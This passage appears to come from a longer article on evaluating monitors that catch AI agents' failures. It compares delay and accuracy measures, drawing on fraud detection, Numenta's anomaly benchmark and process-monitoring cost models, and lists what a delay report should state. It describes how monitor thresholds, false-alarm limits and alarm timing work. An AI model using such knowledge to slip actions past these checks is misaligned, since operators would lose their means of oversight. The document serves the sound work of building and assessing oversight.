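This problem arose in fraud detection in the 1990s. In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) gave a general name to the task of noticing important changes in behaviour. In a talk with the same title, Provost (2001) used the phone records of a customer who normally called from New York. Starting at 1:45 one morning, someone made three fraudulent calls from Boston within about five minutes. Two more fraudulent calls followed the next evening. An alarm after the third call could still prevent the last two, while an alarm after the fifth could prevent none. Both alarms would score the same on a measure that only counts detected accounts.

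In Provost's scheme, the value of a correct alarm depends on when it comes, and the evaluator counts false alarms per unit of time. An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve shows how timeliness changes with the false-alarm rate, much as a ROC curve does for recall. The documentation of Temporian, a software library for time-stamped data, uses both kinds of curve to evaluate alarms on 28 data-centre computers. For monitors of AI agents, an AMOC curve would show whether one monitor is faster than another at every false-alarm rate or only at the rate its developers chose.

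The software company Numenta combined timeliness and accuracy into one score for its anomaly detection benchmark. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes the benchmark, which has 58 data files, including server loads and machine temperatures. Each labelled anomaly has a window around it. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and it earns more points the earlier it comes. Misses and alarms outside the windows lose points. Users can choose among three sets of weights, depending on whether they worry more about misses or false alarms.

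Numenta's own detector scored 64.7 out of 100 with the standard weights, and a detector that raised alarms at random scored 16.8. The random detector scored above zero because the researchers tuned each detector's threshold to maximise its score on the same data. The detectors ranked in the same order with all three sets of weights.

The windows are centred on the labels, so an alarm before the labelled anomaly scores higher than one at it. This makes sense for a machine whose temperature changes subtly before it breaks down. But a false alarm that happens to come early in a window also gets extra credit. The same can happen when evaluators score agent monitors by how far ahead of an event they raise an alarm.

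Other researchers have criticised the benchmark. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) argues that rewarding only the first early alarm may suit some uses but not every anomaly that lasts for a while. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) reports Singh and Olinsky's complaint that the scoring function is not clearly defined for every situation.

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, accept that timing can matter. They give the example of a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each day, so that catching the first anomaly saves ten batches and catching the last saves one. But they find Numenta's score very hard to interpret and say that almost no one uses it. They recommend using test series with exactly one anomaly and scoring detectors on whether they locate it.

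Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh also found at least seven unlabelled events that deserved a label just as much, such as Labor Day and a large protest. A detector that promptly flagged these events would lose points for false alarms, and a more elaborate timing score would not correct the labels.

*Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) accounts for timeliness in a cost model for business processes. The model uses four quantities: the cost of intervening, the cost of a bad outcome, the extra cost of intervening needlessly, and the share of the bad outcome's cost that an intervention avoids. This share is often smaller when the intervention comes later. For example, if someone wrongly receives unemployment benefits, an alarm can stop future payments but rarely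 recovers past ones.

The loss formula for A and B is a simple version of this model. With a miss cost of 40, an alarm from A avoids 90% of the cost and an alarm from B avoids 50%. Adding the cost of intervention gives a condition for using a monitor at all:

(errors caught) × (cost avoided − cost of intervention) > (false alarms) × (cost of intervention + extra cost of a false alarm).

Teinemaa and colleagues tested the approach on records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. Never raising an alarm was cheapest when a bad outcome cost no more than an intervention, while raising one at the start of every case was cheapest when the outcome cost far more. Between these extremes, a threshold chosen to minimise costs on past cases beat the fixed rules in all but one comparison. An operator who knows these costs can therefore choose the false-alarm rate along with the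 monitor instead of fixing it in advance.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a follow-up, uses the same four quantities, which are hard to estimate for agents. The 2018 model also assumes that every alarm leads to an intervention and does not account for staff workload, so it leaves out the queue that false alarms create.

### The case for accuracy measures

Measuring delay requires someone to find the onset, which is expensive, and people often disagree about where it is. Lavin and Ahmad note that accurate labels for every type of anomaly are often too expensive to collect. A test can often show that an agent's run failed without anyone finding the step where it went wrong, and even experts often disagree about that step.

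Comparing two monitors requires less precise labels than measuring the delay of either one. If their alarms come at steps 20 and 26 of the same failed run, the second is six steps slower whether the error began at step 5 or step 15. The comparison can also include misses, if each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the run and as a lead of zero. Delay and lead then still add up to the same total for every monitor, so the monitor with the longer average lead has a shorter average delay by the same number of steps.

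This works only if no alarm comes before the onset. For each alarm, someone still has to judge whether the error had already begun, but that is usually easier than finding its exact first step. The result does not hold for lead measured as a share of the run, because averaging shares gives each step less weight in longer runs.

Another argument for accuracy measures is that there are often too few failures to estimate average delay precisely. Kumar and colleagues had 71, of which CURA caught about 30 at the 10% limit. If delays had a standard deviation of 15 steps and two monitors each caught a different set of 30 failures, the difference in their average delays would have a standard error of about 4 steps, so a five-step advantage could easily be chance. Comparing the monitors on the same runs can reduce this uncertainty. Planted errors can supply more cases, provided they resemble natural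 ones. Restricted mean delay also uses all 71 failures, but that is still a small sample.

Timing is irrelevant when the operator only has to decide whether to accept finished work. The operator then needs to know how well the risk score ranks completed runs. In one test, Kumar and colleagues ranked completed runs by risk and withheld the riskiest fifth, which contained 52% of the failures. Of the remaining runs, 88% solved their tasks, compared with 80% of all runs.

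### Actions that cannot be undone

The case for accuracy is strongest when a single irreversible action does the harm, because even the fastest alarm comes too late. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a message as examples of irreversible actions. Actions in a test environment are reversible, and those taken through another company's software may be reversible under some conditions.

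The report argues that the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and what the agent can do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The stakes are high for an agent that handles medical decisions and low for one that schedules meetings. The report recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

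Delay can still matter before an irreversible action if the error began earlier. Suppose an agent selects the wrong account and pays it some steps later. If A's alarms always come 4 steps after the error, B's always come 20 steps after it, and any alarm stops the agent, the share of wrong payments each prevents is:

| Steps between the error and the payment | Prevented by A | Prevented by B |
|---|---|---|
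| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% |
| 30 | 60% | 80% |

If the agent selects the account and pays it in the same step, the operator needs a check that can block the payment.

Such a check needs high recall and few false alarms. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, and the check blocks 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. A person takes 10 minutes to review each blocked payment and always decides correctly. By the condition from process monitoring, the check is worth using only if a wrong payment costs more than about 65 minutes of the reviewer's time. A large transfer meets this condition, but a one-dollar purchase may not. The operator could leave small purchases to a monitor that reviews them afterwards.

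Whether a fast alarm is useful depends on whether the error can be reversed and how much time is left before it causes harm. If an agent gives a patient wrong dosage advice, for example, a prompt alarm can let a nurse correct it before the next dose. High stakes alone therefore do not make accuracy a better measure than delay.

### What a report of delay should state

A delay such as "4 steps" is hard to interpret on its own. To make it usable, evaluators should report:

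- The rule for the onset, who applied it, and how closely the labellers agreed. They should also say whether errors that the agent later corrected count. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, for example, defines an onset only for runs that end in failure.
- The number of errors tested, and how many alarms came before the onset, after it or never.
- The treatment of misses and early alarms, including any limit on delay. The curve of errors still undetected at each delay is more useful than an average.
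- The false-alarm limit per step, run or hour, and the actual rate on healthy runs that played no part in setting the threshold.
- The typical time per step, whether the agent pauses at an alarm, and how long people take to respond.
- The result for a simple alternative, such as a timer, at the same false-alarm rate.

This can take only a few sentences. For monitor A, an invented report might read:

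"We planted errors in 200 runs. The monitor raised an alarm after the error began in 120 runs, before it began in 10, and never in 70. The average delay was 4 steps for the 120 caught errors and 18.4 steps when we counted the other 80 as 40 steps each. The monitor interrupted 9 of 300 new healthy runs. A timer that interrupted as many healthy runs had an average delay of 31 steps, counted the same way as the 18.4. The median step took 2 seconds. The agent paused at each alarm, and a reviewer responded after a median of 6 minutes."
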